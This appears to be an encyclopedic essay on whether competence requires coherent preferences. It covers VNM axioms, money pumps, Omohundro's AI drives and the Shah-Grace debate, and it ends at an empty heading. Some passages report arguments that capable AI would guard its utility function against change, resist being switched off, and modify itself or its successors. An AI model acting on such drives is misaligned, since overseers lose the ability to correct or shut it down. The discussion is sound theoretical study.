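# Does Goal-Directed Competence Require Coherent Values?

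## What competence and coherent values mean

Goal-directed competence is how reliably an agent (a person, animal, organisation or machine) brings about the outcomes it aims at, across many goals and circumstances. Decision theorists, psychologists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether such competence depends on coherent values, meaning roughly wants that fit together. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because writers use "coherent" to mean different things.

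In *The Autobiography of Benjamin Franklin*, the American printer, scientist and diplomat describes his plan to live without committing any fault at any time. While he guarded against one fault, another surprised him, and "inclination was sometimes too strong for reason". He never mastered the virtue he called Order, which meant a place for every paper and an hour for every task. He relapsed so often that he nearly gave up, and he compares himself to a man who wanted the whole face of his ax as bright as its edge, but grew tired of turning the grindstone and decided that he liked a speckled ax best. Yet Franklin rose from poverty and obscurity to become one of the most famous men of his century.

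Speckles on the face of an ax don't affect how well it cuts, because only the edge does the cutting. Franklin's disorder may likewise have done him little harm. Or it may have harmed him a good deal while his talents made up for it, which is closer to his own account. He said that a very good memory kept him from feeling his lack of method when he was young, and that he felt it sharply once his memory failed. This leaves open whether a more consistent Franklin would have achieved more, and whether an agent far more capable than Franklin could stay as inconsistent as he was.

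### Competence, knowledge and problem-solving

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter supply the usual starting point. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gathered definitions from psychologists and drew a common core from them: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Among their sources was R. J. Sternberg's notion of "successful intelligence", a person's skill at attaining whatever he or she wants in life, whether that is good school marks or a career in basketball. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

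$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent and μ ranges over all the environments that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in a given environment. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. No one can compute K exactly, so the formula is more a definition than a usable test.

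V is an expected value, so a lucky outcome doesn't raise an agent's score. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and hands one over each time the player answers yes. Unknown to the player, a yes in the thirteenth round means death. A dim player who hasn't noticed that yes earns money may say no in that round and live, but yes was still the intelligent choice. The measure also reflects breadth, because it sums V over many environments. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer built for the game, would need its engineers to adapt it.

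The formula also doesn't specify how the agent works internally. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong similarly judges an agent by whether it effectively achieves its goals in general situations, whatever process goes on inside it. This matters because if competence were defined to include consistent values, the answer to the main question would be yes by stipulation.

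People fit the scheme poorly in one respect, because Legg and Hutter's agent receives its goal from outside, as a stream of reward, whereas people set their own goals and change them. Someone who builds up a firm, sells it to found a school and then closes the school to go sailing has succeeded at every project, but has achieved rather little if the whole run is judged by what remains at the end. Anyone who calls this person competent has chosen to score each project separately, often without noticing.

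Competence differs from knowledge, since a library holds plenty of knowledge and does nothing with it. It differs from raw problem-solving too. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models use the abilities they have. They defined goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of abilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

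so that 1 means full use and 0 means no better than chance. A weak model can score 1 if it does its best with what it has. In one task a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Each measurement carried random error of about a tenth of the block's height, and the model could repeat measurements as often as it liked. Most models estimated a block's height fairly well when that was the whole job, and much worse when it was a step towards a tower, often because they took too few measurements. The tests took place in March and April 2025, on eight models of which most were already older than that, and the scores say little about current systems. The distinction holds all the same: an agent can possess a skill and fail to bring it to bear.

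Competence also does not rule out distraction. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a small language model navigating a grid reached goals that required intermediate steps, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals biased its path.

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) describes an entity's effective capability as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. For example, an agent with a capability of 10 that applies 90 per cent of it coherently has an effective capability of 9, while an agent with a capability of 100 that applies 30 per cent coherently has an effective capability of 30. The second agent is more than three times as effective, despite being less coherent.

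### The four axioms and the utility function

The most precise account of coherence comes from decision theory. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences among outcomes and lotteries over them.

- Completeness: faced with any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. Offered a job in Leeds and a job in Lisbon, she can name the better one or say that they are equally good.
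- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles. If she prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, she prefers coffee to water.
- Continuity: where one option ranks between two others, some lottery over the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. If she prefers £100 to £50 and £50 to nothing, there is some chance of winning £100 that she would value the same as £50 in hand.
- Independence: mixing the same third possibility into two options, with the same probability, leaves their order alone. If she prefers a trip to Rome to a trip to Paris, she prefers a one-in-ten chance of Rome to a one-in-ten chance of Paris.

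Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet all four conditions behaves as if it had a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. In principle, these numbers are simple to work out from the agent's preferences. Suppose a woman likes a week by the sea best, a week in the hills next and a week at home least, and we give the sea a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. By continuity, there is some lottery between sea and home that she likes exactly as much as the hills. If that lottery gives her a 0.7 chance of the sea, the hills have a utility of 0.7. A coin toss between sea and home has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so she prefers the hills. Any other two numbers for sea and home would lead to the same decisions, as long as the sea's number is higher.

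An agent can satisfy the axioms, and so act as if it were maximising a utility function, without calculating anything. Armstrong distinguishes a utility function that a programmer writes into a machine from one that merely summarises preferences an agent already has. He counts humans among the agents whose design is not based on a utility function.

The theory is also primarily about how people should choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats it that way, though it notes that economists often use the theory to describe how people do choose. A companion entry from 2022 lists goods with no common measure among the main challenges to the theory as a standard. Such goods challenge completeness. Someone torn between a career in music and one in law may prefer neither and yet not be indifferent. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year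 in one career would settle the matter, and it doesn't. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete.

### Three senses of coherence

An agent that satisfies the axioms is coherent in the sense of preference consistency, meaning that its choices contain no cycles or reversals. People also call an agent coherent when it has a single purpose, so that everything it does serves one fixed goal. A third sense is coordination of parts, in which an agent's components, and its successive selves over time, help one another's work instead of undoing it.

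Different senses of coherence are easy to confuse. In a survey on intelligence and coherence, Sohl-Dickstein asked raters how well an entity's behaviour looks like the pursuit of one fixed utility function, how well it fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". He presented these as one question, phrased several ways to reduce ambiguity, but a rater could reasonably give the same thermostat, person or large company a different score on each wording.

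A thermostat clearly has a single purpose. It also passes Armstrong's informal test for having a goal, which is to reach similar outcomes from very different starting positions. Its preferences are trivially consistent, because a preference cycle needs at least three options and a simple thermostat has only two, on and off. It also has hardly any parts that could work against each other. Yet it has almost no competence, because it pursues only one goal in one kind of setting.

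A person can have consistent preferences without having a single purpose. For example, a woman might never reverse herself when choosing among jobs, flats or holidays, yet care about her children, chess and her church, none of them as a means to the others. A utility function can still describe her because it can weigh any number of separate goods against each other, so maximising a utility function doesn't mean wanting only one thing. If she also books a gym class every Sunday evening and cancels it every Monday morning, her preferences may satisfy all four axioms at each moment, but they reverse between the two days. Whether this counts as inconsistent preference or poor coordination depends on whether we apply the axioms at a moment or over time.

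A large company can have an agreed purpose, profit, and still have a sales department that promises what the engineers cannot deliver. Its board's preferences may also be intransitive, going round in a circle, even when each director's are transitive. Suppose there are three directors. The first ranks expansion above price cuts and price cuts above a dividend. The second ranks price cuts first, then a dividend, then expansion, and the third ranks a dividend first, then expansion, then price cuts. By two votes to one, the board prefers expansion to price cuts, price cuts to a dividend, and a dividend to expansion.

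Coherence, in the sense of coordinated parts, can be relative or absolute. A commenter suggested these names in 2026 on the discussion forum LessWrong, under the post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. Relative coherence is how well an agent arranges its parts compared with what small rearrangements of the same parts would achieve. Absolute coherence is how much the agent can put together at all. An infant has perhaps five possible actions and directs them fairly well towards food and sleep, so its relative coherence is high. An adult who has learnt some theorems well enough to do the textbook exercises, but doesn't see how they bear on the rest of mathematics, can do more than before but has become less coherent in the relative sense. The same commenter thought Google was less coherent today than when it had fewer than ten employees, though far more capable.

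On this usage, a nematode worm may well have more relative coherence than a human being, even though the human is more dangerous. Humans are formidable because of their absolute coherence, but absolute coherence is so close to competence that saying competence requires it is nearly circular. The interesting questions are about relative coherence and the other two senses.

### Requiring, helping and accompanying

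People who link competence with coherence may be making one of three claims. The first is that competence requires coherence, so no agent can be very competent without being coherent. The second is only that coherence helps, so if two agents are otherwise alike, the more coherent one achieves more. The third is that, among agents that actually exist, the more competent ones also tend to be more coherent, for whatever reason.

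One highly competent but incoherent agent would refute the claim that competence strictly requires coherence, but not the claim that it requires some minimum. Franklin is evidence of that limited kind, and his complaint about old age suggests that order would have helped him. Showing that coherence helps would require changing an agent's coherence without changing its abilities, which is hard to do with people. A survey of many agents could show that competence and coherence go together, but not whether coherence helps. Larger agents have more parts to coordinate, so capability could rise while coherence falls, even if each agent would benefit from being more coherent.

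Theorists who argue from money pumps use "coherence" to mean consistent preferences. A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off by its own lights. These theorists claim that consistency helps, and some expect any very capable agent to have it. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) uses a sense of coherence closer to single purpose, and its measure is designed to detect behaviour close to the best possible for some simple goal. The paper treats coherent, goal-directed behaviour as a prerequisite for an AI system to pursue a goal its makers did not intend. That is a claim about what a particular danger requires, not about competence in general.

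Sohl-Dickstein disputes the claim that intelligence and coherence go together. His "hot mess theory" holds that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. By intelligence he meant raw capability, and he told his raters that the question was "explicitly not about competence". His own equation still implies that coherence helps, since a larger coherent fraction always means more effective capability. One reply under *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* was that an agent can look less coherent because it has become less of a stimulus-response machine, and so more goal-directed. The AI company Anthropic took up the theory in 2026 and described incoherence as self-undermining behaviour without any consistent objective, but its experiments measured error-incoherence, the share of a system's error that comes from varying answers rather than from repeating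 the same wrong answer. A second commenter in the thread under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argued that competence of one kind does require coherence over time, because a system that solves new problems by long chains of inference has to stay coherent throughout the chain.

The dispute over human emotion is also about coordination of parts. Some hold that people owe their achievements to means-end reasoning, which is choosing actions by predicting their results and comparing those results with what one wants. They think moods and reflexes mostly interfere with this reasoning, and that people would do better with less interference. Psychologists of emotion answer that people need some of these moods and reflexes. Researchers who study bounded rationality, or good decision-making with limited time, information and computing power, are more concerned with whether preferences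 are consistent. Many of them would agree that consistency helps, but want to know how much of these limited resources it requires.

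## Why inconsistent preferences are said to cost an agent its goals

The main argument that competence requires consistent preferences is that inconsistent ones lead an agent to give up things it wants and get nothing in return. The standard demonstration is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and cares enough about each difference to pay £1 for the better item. It starts with A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and £1, and the agent accepts because it prefers C to A. It then pays £1 to exchange C for B, and another £1 to exchange B for A. After three swaps the agent holds A again and is £3 poorer. Its preferences give it no reason to refuse a second round.

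In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, uses a pizza example to argue that circular preferences are a problem because they can lose a person money for nothing in return. In his example, someone prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. If he starts with a mushroom slice, he will pay a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swap that for onions and the onions for mushrooms, both for free. He ends with the slice he started with and a penny less. He needs to be willing to pay for only one of the three swaps. Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy, because he could have kept both the slice and the penny by refusing every offer. The argument doesn't show which preference he should drop. Any of the six ways to rank three toppings without ties would protect him from this loss.

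An agent with circular preferences can waste resources even without a trader to exploit it. Steve Omohundro (2007), a computer scientist, imagined a system that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It keeps driving around the bay, using up petrol and time. Like the pizza eater, this system has to go round a loop before it loses anything, but a more ordinary kind of inconsistency wastes resources without a loop.

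### A budget with two prices

A health authority pays £2 million for each life it saves through one programme, perhaps a transplant service, and refuses to fund another, perhaps a vaccination campaign, that would save lives at £0.2 million each. If it moved £2 million from transplants to vaccination, the same money would save ten lives instead of one. More generally, if the authority pays p per life in one place and could pay a lower price q in another, moving a sum M changes the number of lives saved by

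$$\Delta = \frac{M}{q} - \frac{M}{p}$$

which is above zero whenever q is below p. So an authority that saves as many lives as its budget allows must act as though it had one price for a life, funding whatever costs less and refusing whatever costs more.

Yudkowsky makes this argument using Robert, a hospital administrator from a psychology experiment published in 2000. The subjects read that Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs, and most of them got angry with him for even considering the question. Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100 million and more options, including a dialysis machine that saves three lives for $100,000 and hygiene training for nurses that saves a hundred lives for $10,000. Per life saved, the training costs $100, the machine about $33,000 and the transplant $1 million. Robert may find it abhorrent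 to put a price on a life, and may never have a figure in mind, but if no single price fits his decisions, he could have saved more people with the same money.

This conclusion is exact only if Robert can spend a little more or less on each option. An option that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million costs $2,000 a life, but he doesn't have $200 million. Or he may have $4 million left and have to spend it saving eight lives, because he can't afford a $5 million option that saves fifteen at a lower cost per life.

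The argument also works if Robert doesn't count all lives equally. Suppose he gives extra weight to children, and moves money in one ward so that two more children live and eight more old people die. In another ward he moves money the other way, so that two more children die and four more old people live. Overall, the same number of children survive as before, but four fewer old people do. This is a loss however much he values a child's life, and it happens because he gave up four old people for each child saved in one ward but saved only two for each child lost in the other. Yudkowsky generalises this to any list of goods. Either the agent's choices fit some fixed set of exchange rates, or rearranging them would give it more of one good and no less of the others.

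The budget example ties consistency to achievement more closely than the money pump does. A money pump needs a trader who knows the agent's preferences and wants to profit from them, and the agent could protect itself by refusing to trade with strangers. The health authority loses lives merely because it has limited money and more than one use for it. Nearly every agent with goals is in that position, if only because its time is limited. Saving lives is also the authority's purpose, whereas the victim of a money pump loses money, which matters only for what he could have bought with it. The authority may never notice its loss, because the transplant service does save lives and nobody counts the nine extra people whom the same £2 million could have saved elsewhere.

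This kind of waste also arises between the parts of an agent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page from a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of two people who want to go to different places and keep changing who drives. They will get less far in any direction than either would alone. Similarly, a company that goes through three chief executives with different views may try to expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its main business the next. Each driver and each executive may have perfectly consistent preferences, but because they don't coordinate, the car and the company behave as though their preferences kept reversing.

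### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

People who make these arguments often cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, but the theorem itself has nothing to do with losses. It establishes that, if an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, there is a utility function u such that, for any two lotteries L and M,

$$L \succsim M \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i)$$

The symbol on the left means that the agent likes L at least as much as M, and pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that L and M, respectively, give the outcome xᵢ. Only one function satisfies this condition, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

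The holiday example from the previous section shows roughly why this is true. The woman there likes a week in the hills as much as a 0.7 chance of the sea and a 0.3 chance of staying at home. If we offer her a coin toss between the hills and home, independence means we can replace the hills with the lottery she likes equally well. The toss then becomes a 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 chance of the sea, and otherwise home. We can reduce every gamble over the three holidays to a single chance of the sea in this way. That chance is the gamble's expected utility, and she prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility.

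The theorem assumes that the agent has preferences over every possible lottery, including those it will never meet, and cares only about the overall chance of each outcome, however many stages the lottery has. It also assumes that the chances are given in advance. Leonard Savage, and later Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, extended the result to agents who have to rely on their own degrees of belief. The four axioms are assumptions too. Omohundro defends completeness by pointing out that an agent may face a choice between any two outcomes and will then have to choose. But having to choose isn't the same as having a preference, as the debate over incomplete preferences shows.

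The theorem implies that an agent whose choices fit no utility function must break at least one axiom. To show that the agent loses something by doing so, we need a separate argument for each axiom, and the circular money pump supports only transitivity.

For independence, Yudkowsky uses a version of the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about choices between gambles. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. If we set the utility of getting nothing at 0, the first preference requires

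$$u(\$1\text{m}) > 0.9\,u(\$5\text{m})$$

and the second requires

$$0.45\,u(\$5\text{m}) > 0.5\,u(\$1\text{m}), \quad\text{that is,}\quad 0.9\,u(\$5\text{m}) > u(\$1\text{m})$$

No utility function satisfies both preferences. To turn the conflict into a loss, Yudkowsky imagines a coin toss and a switch that starts at A. If the coin lands heads, the player gets nothing. If it lands tails, he gets $1 million with the switch at A, or a 90 per cent chance of $5 million with the switch at B. Before the toss, A gives him a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and B gives him a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, so he pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin then lands tails, A would give him $1 million for certain, so he pays another penny to move the switch back. He has spent two cents, and the switch is where it started. If the coin lands heads, he has spent one cent and gets nothing.

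The player may be paying for the comfort of certainty. Yudkowsky accepts that this comfort has some value, but thinks a minute of it is a poor reason to give up a likely $5 million. He thinks the player should ask whether the extra $4 million would improve his life at least one-ninth as much as the first million would, and make both choices on that basis.

The philosopher Adam Bales notes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that the literature contains arguments from sure loss for completeness, transitivity and independence, but none for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might refuse to accept any risk of a disaster, however small, for a better prize. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of the disaster, and also to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. These payments may be excessive, but each one buys a little safety, so the agent isn't certain to lose.

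Yudkowsky relies less on von Neumann and Morgenstern than on a family of results he calls coherence theorems, especially Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. In his summary, any rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian updating from some starting set of probabilities or does strictly worse than some rule that does. This is closer to what the argument needs, because it is directly about dominated strategies. He admits that he can't reduce the theorem to a simple demonstration and that his own examples aren't proofs. A later forum post, *There are no coherence theorems*, collects and disputes statements of the general claim, such as that any system either acts like a maximiser of expected utility or throws away resources.

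### From losses to consistent agents

Even if every inconsistency sets back an agent's goals, the agent might remain inconsistent. Omohundro grants that the economic theory of rationality describes people rather badly, though he expects it to describe advanced AI extremely well. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the expected utility theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximiser. That conclusion also requires claims about what agents and their surroundings are like. Bales sets out a short version of the argument in order to reject it. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows.

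1. An agent whose preferences satisfy the four axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility. (A theorem.)
2. An agent that breaks an axiom will, in some possible series of choices, end up worse off by its own lights. (A mathematical claim, which depends on assumptions about how the agent makes choices in sequence, and which lacks an argument for continuity.)
3. Real surroundings present such choices often enough, and at a high enough cost, to make a real difference to what the agent achieves. (An empirical claim about surroundings.)
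4. A sufficiently capable agent notices these losses, wants to avoid them and is able to change its own preferences. (An empirical claim about agents.)
5. Where agents don't repair themselves, designers, training or competition will remove the ones that lose most. (An empirical claim about surroundings.)
6. Removing the inconsistencies costs less than leaving them in place. (An empirical claim about both.)

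The conclusion is that highly capable agents will have consistent preferences, or nearly so, and will therefore act as if they had a utility function. This conclusion requires either self-repair or outside selection, but not both. The agent also doesn't need to have a single purpose. Omohundro's example is a machine that wants to play both chess and checkers, and so has to decide how much weight to give each.

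Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that a goal-directed system has reason to repair its own circular preferences. He starts from a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it is built from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. If the system is advanced enough, it can also change its own software and hardware. Such changes are especially valuable because an improvement made today benefits the system for its entire future. Removing circular preferences is one of these improvements, since they continually waste the system's resources. Omohundro also thinks that the repair takes little effort. The system can write its preferences down as a utility function, which gives each option a number. This rules out circular preferences because if A's number is higher than B's, and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's.

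Once the system has a utility function, Omohundro expects it to protect that function from change. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, he imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to burn them. The agent would then work against everything it had wanted before. This extends the demand for consistency from the agent's preferences at one moment to its preferences over time. He allows a few exceptions, including one he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict may gain by giving itself a new desire, such as revenge at any cost, and letting its opponent know, because the opponent then has a reason not to attack.

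Self-Aware Systems' *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011), a set of slides from Omohundro's website, lists as a theorem that rational systems won't change their utility functions. One stated assumption is that changing itself reduces the system's utility. But the theorem covers only systems that are already rational, so it can't show that an irrational system will become rational. According to the same slides, "full rationality is too expensive" for any real system.

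AI Impacts breaks the self-repair premise into four conditions, and any of them could fail:

- The agent has to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it lies in a logical relation among thousands of preferences that the agent can't easily inspect.
- The realistic chance of a loss has to be large enough for the agent to give the problem priority.
- The agent has to treat the loss as a reason to change. An agent that has gone round a money pump could instead infer that losing £3 was a good thing, since it consisted of three exchanges that were each good.
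- The agent has to be able to alter its preferences.

People often fall short on the last of these. Omohundro says we don't yet understand our own "machine code" and have little ability to change our hardware, though he counts cognitive behavioural therapy, hypnosis, drugs and exercise as partial substitutes. He expects AI systems to be far less limited. Bales isn't sure that AI systems will modify themselves to avoid exploitation, so he examines the case for outside selection.

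Omohundro argues that markets and evolution both select against inconsistency. If a trader's bets are inconsistent, others have an incentive to find the combination that is certain to lose him money. If an animal behaves inconsistently, rival species that can take advantage of it will do so, and natural selection tends to remove the fault. But rivals put pressure only on the faults they are currently exploiting, which, he thinks, is why people act very rationally in situations that arose often in their evolutionary past and make systematic mistakes in new ones. A self-improving AI, by contrast, could look for its own weaknesses before anyone exploited them.

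Bales describes three sources of selection in the case of AI. Human researchers work hard to make systems more capable. Developers and investors keep and fund the most capable systems and drop the rest. AI systems increasingly help to improve other AI systems, for example by generating training data or finding better training algorithms. A training process that scores a system on its results will also give low scores to behaviour that keeps returning to where it started.

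All of these processes select for competence, though, and favour consistency only to the extent that inconsistency makes a system less competent. A developer who drops the weaker of two systems usually doesn't check whether its preferences are transitive. Similarly, an agent has little reason to repair a fault in itself that does it almost no harm. The arguments from selection and self-repair therefore depend on the claim that inconsistency is harmful in real surroundings, and can't be used to support it. The budget example supports that claim better than the money pump does, because limited resources are much more common than traders who know an agent's preferences. But how much a given agent loses depends on how far apart its prices are and how much it spends at each of them. Grace (2021) draws a correspondingly modest conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.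 According to the AI Impacts page, of which she was the primary author, such a force may push minds towards consistency "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

Yudkowsky's conclusion is also more modest than the numbered argument, and doesn't depend on how an agent came to be consistent. He grants that perfect consistency is usually impossible to compute, so even a very capable machine might go round in circles on some complicated matter. In that case, he says, people wouldn't be able to see the circle either. If we can't catch the machine wasting what it wants, it will look to us as if it has consistent preferences, and we may as well predict its behaviour on that basis. His claim is about machines much more capable than the people watching them. It doesn't imply that a person like Franklin, whose neighbours could see his lapses, had to be consistent to achieve what he did.

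## How much the exploitation arguments prove

An observer has to know a system's goals to tell whether it is wasting resources. Omohundro's system, which keeps driving around the bay between three cities, wastes petrol if its goal is to be in one of them, but not if its goal is to drive in circles. The arguments from loss therefore depend on an independent account of the agent's goals, and critics start from that dependence.

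### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah starts from the standard claim that an agent that departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy. He argues that we can't predict how an agent will behave from this claim, because every possible behaviour fits some utility function.

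It is easy to construct one. Let h be a complete history of the world, including everything the agent does, and let π be the rule by which the agent in fact acts. Then define

$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action the agent takes in } h \text{ is the one that } \pi \text{ picks} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Following π gives an expected utility of 1, and no other way of acting can score higher. So the agent maximises expected utility, whatever it does.

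Suppose a robot lies on the floor and twitches, first an arm, then a leg, then the arm again. Its utility function gives 1 to histories in which it twitches in exactly this pattern and 0 to all others. This robot just twitches, whereas one that aimed to twitch as often as possible would look after its battery and might resist anyone who tried to switch it off. The example works only if the function scores whole histories. If it awarded a point for each correct twitch, the robot might do better by skipping one twitch to plug itself in and collecting more points later.

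The same method can reconcile the behaviour of a money pump's victim with coherent preferences. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Its preferences look circular, but it may simply want a banana first, a carrot second and an apple third, and think the sequence is worth three pennies. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, and who has no complaint about paying twice to end up where he started.

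If a twitching robot maximises expected utility, then maximising expected utility can't be what makes an agent competent. An obvious fix is to let the agent care only about the state of the world at each moment, and not about how it got that way. This would make the system driving around the bay inconsistent again, but it would also rule out many ordinary goals. Someone who wants to run a marathon wants to cover the distance on foot, not just to be past the finishing line. A couple who hope for fifty faithful years can't tell from the state of the world on any one day whether they have had them.

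The repair also allows an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, for which any behaviour is as good as any other. And no agent ever returns to exactly the same state. When the car reaches Palo Alto a second time, it has less petrol and more miles on the clock. To call this the same outcome as before, we have to decide which differences matter, and the axioms don't specify which ones do.

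Bales concludes that we learn nothing from knowing that an agent maximises expected utility unless we also know roughly what it values. We need to know something about its beliefs too, because sufficiently strange beliefs can explain any behaviour just as well as strange values can. He suggests that researchers might get this knowledge by studying how current training methods shape AI systems, or by arguing that successful agents tend to have fairly simple goals. Either way, the argument would lose one of its original attractions, which was that it seemed to predict a great deal from very few assumptions.

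One can accept Shah's construction and still reply that a utility function is only worth attributing to an agent if it helps us predict what the agent will do. We can predict a chess program much more quickly by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code by hand. To predict the twitching robot in this way, we would need a program that modelled the whole world, worked out the consequences of every possible twitch and chose the one with a utility of 1. A program that printed "it twitches again" over and over would be far shorter and just as accurate. On this view, an agent is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximising some utility function.

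This test separates the chess program from the robot, but the best way to predict a system's behaviour depends on who is predicting. Someone who knows nothing about computers may predict a laptop best by supposing that it wants things, but would be wrong to conclude that it has goals. We can mostly avoid this problem by using a fixed measure, such as the length of the shortest program that predicts the behaviour. However, the test only defines what it is to have a goal, and gives no reason to think that capable agents must have one.

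### Preferences inside the agent

Grace has two replies to Shah. The first is that he treats a question of probability as a question of logic. Even if a consistent agent could behave in any way at all, some behaviours may be much more likely than others. The second is that consistency is a relation between what an agent does and what it actually wants, so finding a utility function that fits the agent's behaviour doesn't show that the agent is consistent.

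She imagines an assistant program negotiating with a gym for its owner. It offers to pay $5 a week for membership, then agrees to pay $7 for a membership with added morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner would now pay $6 a week for less than he could have had for $5. Perhaps the program just likes agreeing to things, in which case it has done well. But suppose the mechanism that produces its choices includes wanting its owner to have a good membership and to keep his money, and weighs these differently in each comparison. Then the program is giving away something it wants. If it can notice this and change itself, it has a reason to do so, and its behaviour will change.

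Grace compares two couples in parked cars to show that these inner differences are real. One couple is enjoying a chat. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. An observer who looks only at the cars' movements can't tell them apart. But the couple who disagree will probably settle the matter and drive off, while the other couple will probably stay.

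Grace also expects that an agent that repairs its inconsistencies will usually still want much the same things. A creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a single rate, such as twelve. It is very unlikely to end up wanting to ride a dolphin, or wanting one exact sequence of red and blue balls. Grace therefore expects such agents to pursue their old goals with less waste, and few of them to become twitching robots.

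This pressure doesn't apply to every odd preference. A creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is consistent, and has no reason of its own to change. But if the creature is a machine, its owner may have a reason to change it. If he refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the machine then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have spent $2 more than they needed to. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and observes that it hasn't made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years.

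A common objection to Grace is that nobody has explained what these inner preferences are. In a footnote, she suggests that part of a creature might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. But this defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's construction seems to apply again. One critic compares utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points run out. We could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but a doctor won't find any health points inside a patient. A defender of the comparison replied that such a number would still be very useful for deciding which patient to treat first. The critic agreed, but thought it wouldn't help anyone design an artificial liver, which requires knowledge of cells and tissues.

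This objection is a good reason to doubt that we can infer a utility function from an agent's internal workings. It does less to weaken the parked-cars example, because we can find out that a couple disagree by asking them, without assigning a utility to anything. People clearly have conflicting wants and often try to reconcile them, so the pressure Grace describes probably applies to them. For a new kind of machine, someone would first have to show that it has wants at all, which the exploitation arguments can't do. At most, they give an agent that already has goals of some sort a reason to pursue them more consistently.

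Grace says it isn't clear even that a genuinely inconsistent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform. AI Impacts raised a version of this worry about the money pump, whose victim might decide that three good exchanges were worth £3. The worry also applies more generally. Suppose a creature is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will swap $2 for an apple, then the apple for $1. It has lost a dollar, but it considers both swaps fair, so by its own standards $1 is as good as $2. By repeating such swaps, it can show that all sums of money are equally good, and so is everything money can buy. A creature that values everything equally has no more reason to become more consistent than to become less so.

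Bales describes a similar problem for an AI system that helps to design its successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C. It would then pay to get A instead of C. The original system prefers C to A, so it would see the successor as paying to make things worse.

People with slightly inconsistent preferences don't regard everything as equally good, and over time they seem to become more consistent more often than they become less so. Presumably they care more about some of their preferences, such as not losing money for nothing, and adjust the others to fit. But the axioms don't guarantee that other agents will do the same. Grace's doubt also applies only to agents that repair themselves. A designer who wants his machine to save money can see that it has lost a dollar,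 however the machine's own preferences rank that outcome.

### Preferences with gaps

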